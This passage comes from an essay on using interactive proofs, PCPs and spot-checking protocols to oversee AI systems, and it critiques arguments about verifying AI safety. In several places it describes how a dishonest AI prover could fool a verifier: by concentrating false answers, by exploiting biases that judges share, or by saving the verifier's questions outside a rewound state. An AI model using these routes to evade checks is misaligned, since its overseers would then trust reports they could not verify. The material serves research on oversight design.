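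However, their model solved 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct, and they called this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid it by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a checkable form while keeping the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%. A model that Kim and Lee trained in a way similar to Kirchner's was right 22.3% of the time.

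Kim and Lee require perfect completeness and a soundness error of zero. They prove that both hold at an equilibrium of the game, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy. But they do not prove that training reaches an equilibrium, and a test set cannot show this either, because it contains only the solutions that particular models wrote.

In the second round of Kim and Lee's training runs, the model arguing for wrong answers needed more training to find solutions that convinced the verifier, but it still found them. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

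## Spot-checking human judgements when a few errors do not matter

The impossibility results for oracles rely on computations in which a single wrong answer can change the outcome, so they do not apply to computations that tolerate a few wrong answers. In a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Chen and colleagues showed that a single untrusted prover can convince a verifier of the result of such a computation, with the verifier asking the judge only a few questions.

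### Robust computations

Suppose a program sends yes-or-no questions to a judge and combines the answers into a verdict. The program is ε-robust on a given input if its verdict stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the answers are false.

Suppose a program asks a lawyer whether each of a contract's 10,000 clauses is acceptable, and approves the contract if at least 9,500 (95%) are. The lawyer would accept only 9,390, so the program should reject the contract. To get it approved, a dishonest prover would have to misreport at least 110 of the lawyer's answers, or 1.1%, so the program is 1%-robust on this contract.

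If the verifier picks a reported answer at random and asks the lawyer the same question, it has a chance of more than 1% of finding a false report. The probability that 300 such checks all miss is below

**0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049**

or about 5%. The length of the contract does not matter. The 300 checks cover 3% of a contract with 10,000 clauses and 0.03% of one with a million. In general, it takes about ln(1/δ)/ε checks to bring the probability of missing every false answer down to δ.

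Robustness depends on the input as well as the program. If the lawyer would accept 9,499 clauses, one false report is enough to change the verdict. Chen and colleagues require the program to be robust on every input, but a program with a sharp threshold usually is not. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) requires robustness only on the input the verifier is checking.

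### Why sampling is not enough

A dishonest prover could get a wrong verdict past all 300 checks in several ways:

- It announces that the program approved the contract, then answers every sampled question truthfully. Nobody made it write down the false answers that an approval would need.
- It writes down the true list, with 9,390 acceptances, and falsely claims that the program approves it.
- It gives true answers to easier questions than the ones the program asks, for instance by leaving out a definition that makes a clause harmful.

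The verifier therefore needs a way to ensure that the prover uses only one list of questions and answers. It also needs a proof that the program, given the answers on that list, makes exactly those queries and outputs the claimed verdict. Once the answers are filled in, the program is an ordinary computation without an oracle, so the usual algebraic methods work.

For a simple count, the verifier could sample clauses and estimate the share that the lawyer accepts, without a prover. But in a very long contract, the verifier would need about 4,700 judgements to distinguish 93.9% from 95% with a 5% chance of error either way. With a fixed list, 300 judgements are enough, because a single mismatch exposes the prover. The prover is even more useful when the program does something complicated with the answers.

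### The protocols of July 2026

Chen and colleagues start from an interactive version of a PCP of proximity, which they use to test whether the program approves the contract when given the true list of questions and answers. If the program is robust and should reject, the true list differs from every list that leads to approval in more than a fraction ε of its entries, so the verifier can detect the problem by reading about 1/ε entries.

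The verifier does not have the true list, so it asks the prover for those entries. It then asks the judge each question and compares the judge's answers with the prover's. Another interactive proof shows that the program asks these questions. If both checks succeed, the entries very probably match the true list.

This is harder when questions depend on earlier answers. A program might ask whether clause 14 covers strikes and, only if it does, whether the supplier could have prevented the strike. A false answer to the first question changes what the program asks next, so many later entries can differ from the true list even if the prover reports the judge's answers correctly. Chen and colleagues therefore count false answers level by level. After the prover changes some answers, the program chooses its next questions from the changed list, and the judge's answers to those questions count as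 true.

The prover first sends a checksum for each level of the list. Every later proof includes the claim that the list matches its checksums. The checksums are long enough to rule out a second matching list within the permitted distance. The verifier works backwards from the last level to the first, where the questions depend only on the input.

In a protocol that takes less work, the prover uses a hash tree to commit to the whole list, then proves that it knows a matching list on which the program gives the claimed verdict. The verifier opens 2/ε random entries and checks them with the judge. For ε = 1%, that is 200 entries, and a list with more than 1% false answers goes undetected at most about 13% of the time. Repeating the protocol lowers this chance further.

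Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for programs that are not robust, but it requires an oracle that can supply the values of a low-degree polynomial. The protocol could work for a database whose operator can compute these values, but not for a human judge.

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The program asks ℓ questions in d levels, its circuit has depth D, and its input has length n.

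| Setting | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's computing time | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|
| robust, questions fixed in advance | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | every prover |
| robust, questions depend on earlier answers | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | every prover |
| the same, with a hash tree | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | provers that cannot break the hash function |
| polynomial oracle | 1 | n | provers with limited computing power |

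Without a hash function, the verifier's computing time still grows with the number of questions, ℓ. If ℓ is a million, ε is 1% and D is 20, the term εℓD is 200,000.

### Rewinding the model

Guan and colleagues removed this dependence without a hash function. Their prover records every answer and every intermediate value of the computation, then encodes the record with an error-correcting code. The verifier uses an interactive oracle proof to check that the encoded string is close to the encoding of a record in which the program reaches the claimed verdict. A string that passes this check is close to the encoding of only one record, so the list of answers is fixed.

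The verifier then picks about 1.8/ε of the program's questions at random, which is 180 questions when ε = 1%. With the prover's help, it recovers each question and its claimed answer from the encoding, and puts the question to the judge. One run has a soundness error of at most 1/3, and repeated runs reduce it.

The encoded record is too long for the verifier to read. In most practical systems the prover would commit to it with a hash function, but here the prover is an AI model running on a computer that the verifier controls. The verifier can instead save the model's state after the model computes the record, ask for one position, restore the saved state, and ask for the next. Restoring the state removes the earlier questions, so the answer for each position cannot depend on them, and the answers behave like symbols in a string fixed in advance.

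Without rewinding, the model could adapt its later answers to its earlier ones. For example, the linearity test for the Hadamard code checks whether the third answer is the sum of the first two, so a model that remembered those two could give their sum and pass every time.

The verifier must process the program once in advance. After that, its computing time depends on 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output, apart from logarithmic factors. The protocol is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power.

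Soundness fails if the model has any memory that a rewind does not restore to its earlier state. For example, a model that can write to an outside file or send messages to another program could save the verifier's questions that way and look them up after a rewind. An agent that normally has internet access would therefore have to work in a sealed environment during the check.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

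Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that identified the digit from only six bright pixels of an image, and it was right for 59.4% of random selections. The program checked whether the network's answer was a given digit for many different selections from one image, and took a majority vote.

The protocol was tested on 50 images, with between 256 and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) questions per image. The median fraction of false answers, ε, stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. To reach a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, the verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 questions at every size. This matches the theory, because if 31% of the answers are false, 77 random checks miss them all with probability about 2⁻⁴¹.

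| Questions in the program | Questions the verifier asked | Verifier's time compared with running the program |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| about 1 million | 76 | 4 times as long |
| about 4 million | 76 | 1.17 times as long |
| about 17 million | 78 | 0.39 times as long |
| about 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

Checking became faster than running the program at about seven million questions. At the largest size, checking took 1.9 milliseconds and running the program took 16. The prover took about 0.9 seconds, roughly 60 times as long as running the program.

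Running the program took unusually little time here because each answer came from a precomputed table. A person taking a minute per answer would need about 128 years of continuous work to give 67 million answers, but 80 minutes to give 80.

The experiment measures the resources the protocol uses, but it does not show that the protocol is useful for this task. Guan and colleagues chose images on which the program was robust. They point out that the verifier could have estimated such a clear majority without a prover by asking about as many questions. They have not yet tested programs that process the answers further or choose questions based on earlier answers.

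A separate test without a judge compared rewinding with Flock, a fast proof system that uses hash commitments. Both proved many evaluations of the hash function BLAKE3, and the prover with rewinding was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. It is faster because it does not hash its tables and computes some parts only when the verifier asks for them. It can also use weaker security settings, because a cheating prover gets one attempt, observed by the verifier, instead of unlimited private retries. The comparison does not include the work of copying a large model's state at every rewind, which the protocol counts as zero.

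### Checking without seeing the data

Sometimes the verifier should not see the data behind a claim. An employer may need to know that a worker is fit to work at heights, but has no right to see the worker's medical records. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that zero-knowledge checking is impossible for some computations with a random oracle, even if the verifier may take much longer than the computation.

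One example is a huge table of random bits in which each row has a secret label. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the proof is that row's label. Anyone who knows the label can query the oracle for the bits in that row, but every query contains the label.

Suppose a dishonest prover picks a random row and behaves exactly as an honest prover would if that row contained only zeros. A verifier that never queries the row sees the same messages and oracle answers as it would if the claim were true. To catch the lie, it must query the row, which requires knowing the row's secret label. It must therefore learn the label in an honest run too. The result also covers debate, because the opposing model and the verifier together would learn the label.

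Robustness does not solve this problem, because even one sampled question can reveal the secret. For example, asking a laboratory whether a molecule binds to a target reveals the molecule's structure.

Chiesa and colleagues show that zero-knowledge checking becomes possible if the oracle digitally signs each answer. The prover then proves that it has a complete record of the computation with valid signatures, without revealing the record. This is an ordinary claim that the verifier can check quickly without querying the oracle. The protocol requires a standard assumption about hash functions and a trustworthy signer, but the computation does not have to be robust.

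Signatures save the verifier time, but a lawyer would still have to judge and sign all 10,000 clauses. The method suits databases and laboratory instruments better, because they can easily answer many questions. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) extends both approaches, signed answers and robust computations, to proofs that need no interaction between prover and verifier and that the prover can update as a computation continues.

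### Which tasks are robust?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when people are the judges, because people make mistakes and a verdict that a few mistaken answers could reverse is not very meaningful. This argument is convincing for ratings and averages. For example, if a program estimates what share of a chatbot's replies break a rule, wrong answers to 1% of the questions change the estimate by at most one percentage point.

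Spot-checking is much less convincing for a contract with one hidden bad clause. Suppose 9,999 clauses are fine and the remaining one lets the supplier cancel at any time without paying. The program with the 95% threshold approves this contract, and a few wrong judgements would not change its verdict, but the client needs a program that rejects any contract with an unacceptable clause. That program's verdict depends on the judgement of the one bad clause, which 300 random checks have only a 3% chance of including. Security reviews have the same problem, because an attacker may need only one flaw in a million lines of code.

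Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust through redundancy, such as rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against occasional mistakes by the judges, but not against a prover that concentrates its lies. Suppose 11 lawyers judge each clause of a 1,000-clause contract, and all of them would reject clause 417. The prover needs to falsify only 6 of the 11,000 answers to reverse the majority on that clause. The verifier would have to check about 4,300 answers for a 95% chance of finding one of the six, while asking one lawyer about every clause would take only 1,000 questions.

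The verifier could imitate an error-correcting code by asking whether a random half of the clauses contains a bad one. A single bad clause would change the answers to half of these questions, but a lawyer would have to read 500 clauses to answer each one.

*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a related open problem, which is to find a general way to make unstable computations in ordinary language stable. The Institute expects most practical computations to have at least one unstable point. For example, a model may first restate the task in more detail, and a mistake there can spoil everything that follows. *Debate update*, a 2020 post on AI debate, also expresses pessimism about whether arguments for many important decisions can be small or robust enough to check in this way.

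Debate can work with a weaker condition than robustness. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies a measure of stability that, roughly, counts how many non-overlapping groups of answers could each reverse the verdict. If reversing the verdict always requires changing more than 1% of the answers, there are fewer than 100 such groups, so a robust computation is also stable in this sense. But a stable computation may not be robust. If the verdict depends on just one particular answer, there is only one such group, yet changing that single answer can reverse the verdict.

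### Judges who share a bias or change their minds

These protocols show that a verdict follows from the judge's answers, but not that the answers are right. A majority vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If 11 lawyers each err on 10% of questions, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they all misjudge the same questions. AISI warns that human biases are highly correlated between judges and over time. A model could learn to write clauses that exploit these biases, and every spot check would then confirm the wrong answer.

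The protocols also assume that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, and they reject if a single sampled answer does not match. An honest prover needs the judge's answers to all the questions. If it has to predict a human judge's answers and is right 99% of the time, it passes 300 checks only about 5% of the time. Even if it makes no errors itself, but the judge changes her mind on one question in a thousand, it passes only 74% of the time.

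The verifier could allow for this by tolerating a few mismatches. If it made 700 checks and accepted up to two mismatches, that prover would pass about 97% of the time, and a list in which 1% of the answers were false would pass about 3% of the time.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes an earlier debate protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed for a judge whose answers vary randomly. The verifier settles a dispute by asking the judge the same question many times and comparing the share of yes answers with the probability the model gave. A formula sets the number of repetitions according to how strongly the judge's probabilities affect the verdict. If shifting all of those probabilities by one percentage point can shift the verdict's probability by at most one point, the formula requires about 20 million independent answers to a single question.

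## Testing an argument about AI that cites the PCP theorem

Arguments about AI sometimes borrow the theorem's conclusion, that a few random reads are enough to check a proof, without its conditions. Six questions help to find what is missing:

- What does the checker sample: a proof in the special format, or an ordinary proof or a list of behaviours?
- Who does the rest of the work, such as reading the claim and writing the encoded proof?
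- If the argument gives a probability, what is it the probability of?
- Does somebody supply a proof, or must the checker settle the question alone?
- What exactly does the proof establish, and who wrote that statement?
- If the argument says that checking is hard, does that apply to the case at hand or only to the worst case?

Several of the passages below do not mention the PCP theorem, but they contain inferences that a reader could easily draw from it. Most of them also get much of the theory right.

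### Sampling behaviours instead of an encoded proof

In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, Carlson (2021) imagines a succession of AI generations, each more powerful than the last. Each generation would have to prove that the rules controlling its behaviour are safe. The first would prove this to humans, and each later one to the weaker generation before it.

One version of the proposal assigns a prime number to every axiom and rule of inference in the control system. A behaviour's number is the product of the primes assigned to the axioms and rules used to derive it. If two axioms have the numbers 2 and 3 and a rule has the number 7, a behaviour derived from all three has the number 42. The system forbids any behaviour whose number shares no factor with the axioms and rules. The verifier picks behaviours at random and asks the prover to derive them, which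 Carlson calls "akin to randomly specifying a number and testing it for primality".

The comparison leaves out why random primality tests work. Michael Rabin proved that if a number is composite, at least three quarters of the random choices in his test expose it, so the chance that ten random choices all miss it is at most about one in a million. Nothing guarantees that an unsafe control system misbehaves in a fixed share of cases, so random sampling can miss a rare harmful behaviour, just as it can miss a single false step in an ordinary proof. An encoded proof does come with such a guarantee, and Carlson's discussion of the PCP theorem does have the prover rewrite its proof first.

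*A not so gentle introduction to the PCP theorem part 1*, a popular introduction by Bégassat, illustrates the limits of sampling with a retailer of rubber ducks, a few of which explode. Testing a few hundred ducks can show that about 99.9% are fine, but it gives "no guarantee at all" that a batch contains no bad one. Similarly, sampling an AI system's behaviour can give an estimate of how often it misbehaves, provided that the tests resemble its actual use, but can't guarantee that it never does.

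### Few reads but a lot of work

Later in Bégassat's story, the manufacturer arrives with a PCP on a hard drive. The retailer reads 360 bits of it and becomes almost certain that none of the 100 trillion ducks will explode.

The story makes clear that the file is huge but leaves out other work. Somebody has to test every duck before there is anything to prove. The verifier also has to read the claim, and if the claim includes a record of every duck, even one bit per duck comes to 12.5 terabytes. A PCP of proximity would let the verifier skip most of the record, but the verifier could not then reliably tell a record with one exploding duck from the record of a safe batch. The retailer could use a shorter claim, such as that a certain laboratory has signed a passing result for each duck, but would then have to trust the laboratory.

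The encoded proof is longer than the ordinary one, so Quanta Magazine's phrase "remarkably succinct" fits what the verifier reads but not the whole proof. Moshkovitz notes that the trade makes sense only if the prover is willing to do the extra work. Anyone making an argument about efficiency should therefore list the prover's work, any preprocessing and the verifier's work separately, as Guan and colleagues do for their rewinding protocol.

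### What the probability refers to

Under the theorem, a shipment containing a bad duck passes one check with a probability of at most 50%. The probability that a shipment is safe after passing also depends on how likely it was to be safe beforehand. Bégassat's manufacturer overlooks this in announcing a "50% guarantee" that the whole shipment is safe after one passed check, and the narrator agrees.

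Suppose only ten shipments in 100 are safe, and the manufacturer can always supply a correct proof for those. All ten pass one check, but up to 45 of the 90 unsafe ones pass too, so a shipment that passes may have only a 10/55, or 18%, chance of being safe. After seven checks, that chance is at least 93%. After the 120 checks in the story, the chance that a passing shipment is unsafe would be below one in 10³⁰, even if only one shipment in a million were safe.

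Carlson also confuses the two probabilities when introducing Rabin's test, giving 1 − 1/4ᵏ as the probability that a number is "a true prime" after k random choices. Carlson later corrects this, explaining that an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ does not mean that the number or behaviour tested has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being composite or unsafe. In the same passage, however, Carlson imagines selling and insuring a "safe AGI" with a failure rate of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. That treats the test's error as the product's failure rate, but the product can also fail because the test checked the wrong property. As Carlson points out, even the test is more likely to go wrong through a hardware fault than through bad luck when the error is that small.

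Zhang and colleagues carefully state that "the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most" a level chosen in advance. This limit applies when a claim is false, and it holds however common false claims are.

### Whether checking is easier than finding

In debates about AI safety, some people argue that complexity theory shows that judging is easier than creating, so people could oversee systems much more capable than themselves. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. Outside NP, judging can be harder than creating. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

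Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that someone who delegates work can refuse whatever they cannot check. If a customer orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one too close to six inches to measure easily, they can ask for a taller one. Wentworth thought this would fail against an adversary, who looks for work that seems clearly fine but is not. His example was software, which is easier to write securely than to verify as secure.

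Christiano accepted that verifying arbitrary software is harder, but argued that once somebody has found a flaw, others can usually confirm it quickly. An AI system could find the flaws. Another participant doubted that this was enough, because fixing reported flaws never shows that none are left.

The two researchers did not settle how often a flaw remains hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth said that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano suggested looking at areas where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if experts cannot follow an argument that a program is vulnerable, the person making the argument can still demonstrate the vulnerability by attacking the program.

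Part of the disagreement disappears if the person who did the work also has to supply a proof. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easy, but telling from 8,051 alone that it is the product of two primes is harder. Whoever did the multiplication can hand over the factors. The author of a program can likewise attach a proof that it halts, and the customer can reject programs that come without one. Christiano's position is therefore convincing for work that can come with such a proof, but less convincing for a claim such as "this software has no security flaw", which may have no short proof even when it is true.

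The PCP theorem does not resolve the dispute. It applies to claims that already have short, checkable proofs, and it reduces the number of positions the verifier reads. It would still be true if P equalled NP, in which case finding those proofs would also take only polynomial time. The theorem does support the claim that people can accept an answer they could never have found, if it comes with a proof they can check. Even the oversight protocols of Chen and colleagues require the verifier to have a description of the computation to be done. They do not show how to oversee an AI system on tasks that nobody knows how to do.

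### What a checked safety proof covers

Carlson proposes that an AI system could supply a PCP as a "validity certificate" for a behaviour. The certificate would show that the behaviour follows from the axioms of the control system, but whether it is safe depends on those axioms. Carlson concedes that nobody can yet state ethical axioms precisely, and calls the methods "necessary but not sufficient" for human safety.

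Elsewhere in the paper, Carlson suggests that enforcing voluntary, non-fraudulent transactions would in principle solve the problem of aligning an AI system's values with human ones. A program could check that rule only after somebody had defined "transaction". If a factory pollutes a river, whoever wrote the definition would have to decide whether this is an involuntary transaction with the people downstream.

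Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) draws the stronger conclusion that, given a proof of safety that a machine can check, "humanity can trust protected machines to design, implement, and execute safe actions". This follows only if "safe" means no more than what the specification requires.

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, an October 2025 talk, Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's alignment team recruited him in 2022 partly to explore whether results such as the PCP theorem could help a weak but trustworthy verifier force a powerful, untrustworthy AI system to tell the truth. To him, the obvious difficulty was that somebody would first have to express "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" in mathematics, which he called "like, 90% of the problem". He still hopes for useful results.

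More modest properties are easier to state in a specification. For example, a checked proof can establish that a program never writes to files outside its own folder, whatever input it receives. This holds even if a hostile AI system wrote both the program and the proof, as long as the compiler and operating system have no faults that break the guarantee.

### Whether hardness rules out verification

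One could argue that nobody can verify what an AI system produces, because fast algorithms cannot even approximate some problems. This version is hypothetical, but there are published arguments for similar conclusions based on other hardness results.

The hypothetical argument rests on a confusion between finding a good solution and checking one. If a model offers an assignment that satisfies 9,900 of a formula's 10,000 clauses, anyone can verify that by counting. Finding a better assignment, or showing that none exists, may be hard. In the PCP theorem, the gap that makes MAX-3SAT hard to approximate also lets a verifier spot-check proofs.

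The closest published argument is in Yao (2025), *The Alignment Trap*, which describes verifying an AI system's safety as coNP-complete "even for non-zero error tolerances". A coNP-complete problem is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true for every assignment. The proof takes a formula with k variables and constructs a system that is unsafe on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. The system's error rate is either 0 or at least 1/2ᵏ, so the result applies only to tolerances below 1/2ᵏ.

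Yao then argues that a practical tolerance of one error in a billion falls within the intractable range. But one in a billion is below 1/2ᵏ only when k is at most 29, and a computer can then try every input, since there are at most about 537 million. For any larger k, testing three billion random inputs would expose an error rate above one in a billion with 95% probability.

Yao's better argument for worst-case analysis is that a capable system may seek out the rare inputs where it can do harm. A low average error rate then gives little assurance of safety, and finding out whether any bad input exists can be hard. But the PCP theorem does not show that the problem stays hard when a constant fraction of unsafe inputs is allowed, because the theorem's gap is a fraction of the constraints that an assignment breaks, while Yao's tolerance is a fraction of the inputs on which a system is unsafe.

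Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verification procedure can be fast, certify every aligned system and never certify a misaligned one. Agarwal uses the example of a program that outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold between 0 and 1, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Programs with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so tests on other inputs give the same results for both. But a verifier that can read the program only has to compare the threshold with 0.05. Reading the parameters of a large neural network is much less informative, and for such networks Agarwal relies on a separate result that checking their properties is NP-hard. Agarwal also accepts that any two of the three goals are possible together. For instance, some tools quickly certify a property over a limited range of inputs but leave some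 aligned systems uncertified.

We can infer little about any single quick answer from NP-hardness. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025) concludes that AI systems which respond quickly to complex rules "cannot be performing complete verification". But if a set of rules has 20 ambiguous terms with two readings each, there are only about a million combinations, which a computer can try in about a second.

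Adams (2026), in *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is*, uses NP-hardness to argue for limits on what any AI system can do. One example is packing a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. But a polynomial-time algorithm can get within 1% of the best value, so NP-hardness doesn't prevent an AI system from doing the same. The argument would be stronger for problems that are also hard to approximate, such as MAX-3SAT.

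A prover can also help with claims that a verifier could not settle alone. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) shows that checking a safety property can be PSPACE-hard even for a fixed, finite system. But if the property can be decided in polynomial memory, IP = PSPACE implies that a fast verifier can check it by questioning a sufficiently powerful prover. Such a prover may not exist in practice, but the hardness result does not rule out this kind of verification.

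These results do make it unrealistic to expect what *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls "a general procedure that can certify alignment across open-ended deployment conditions". The paper accepts that restricted systems and particular properties may still be easy to verify. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a related limit for filters on a language model's output. If no algorithm can decide which outputs a policy allows, and the model can produce every possible output, a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. It can still let through outputs that it has verified as permitted. Similarly, engineers have proved a particular operating-system kernel correct without having to decide whether every other program is correct.
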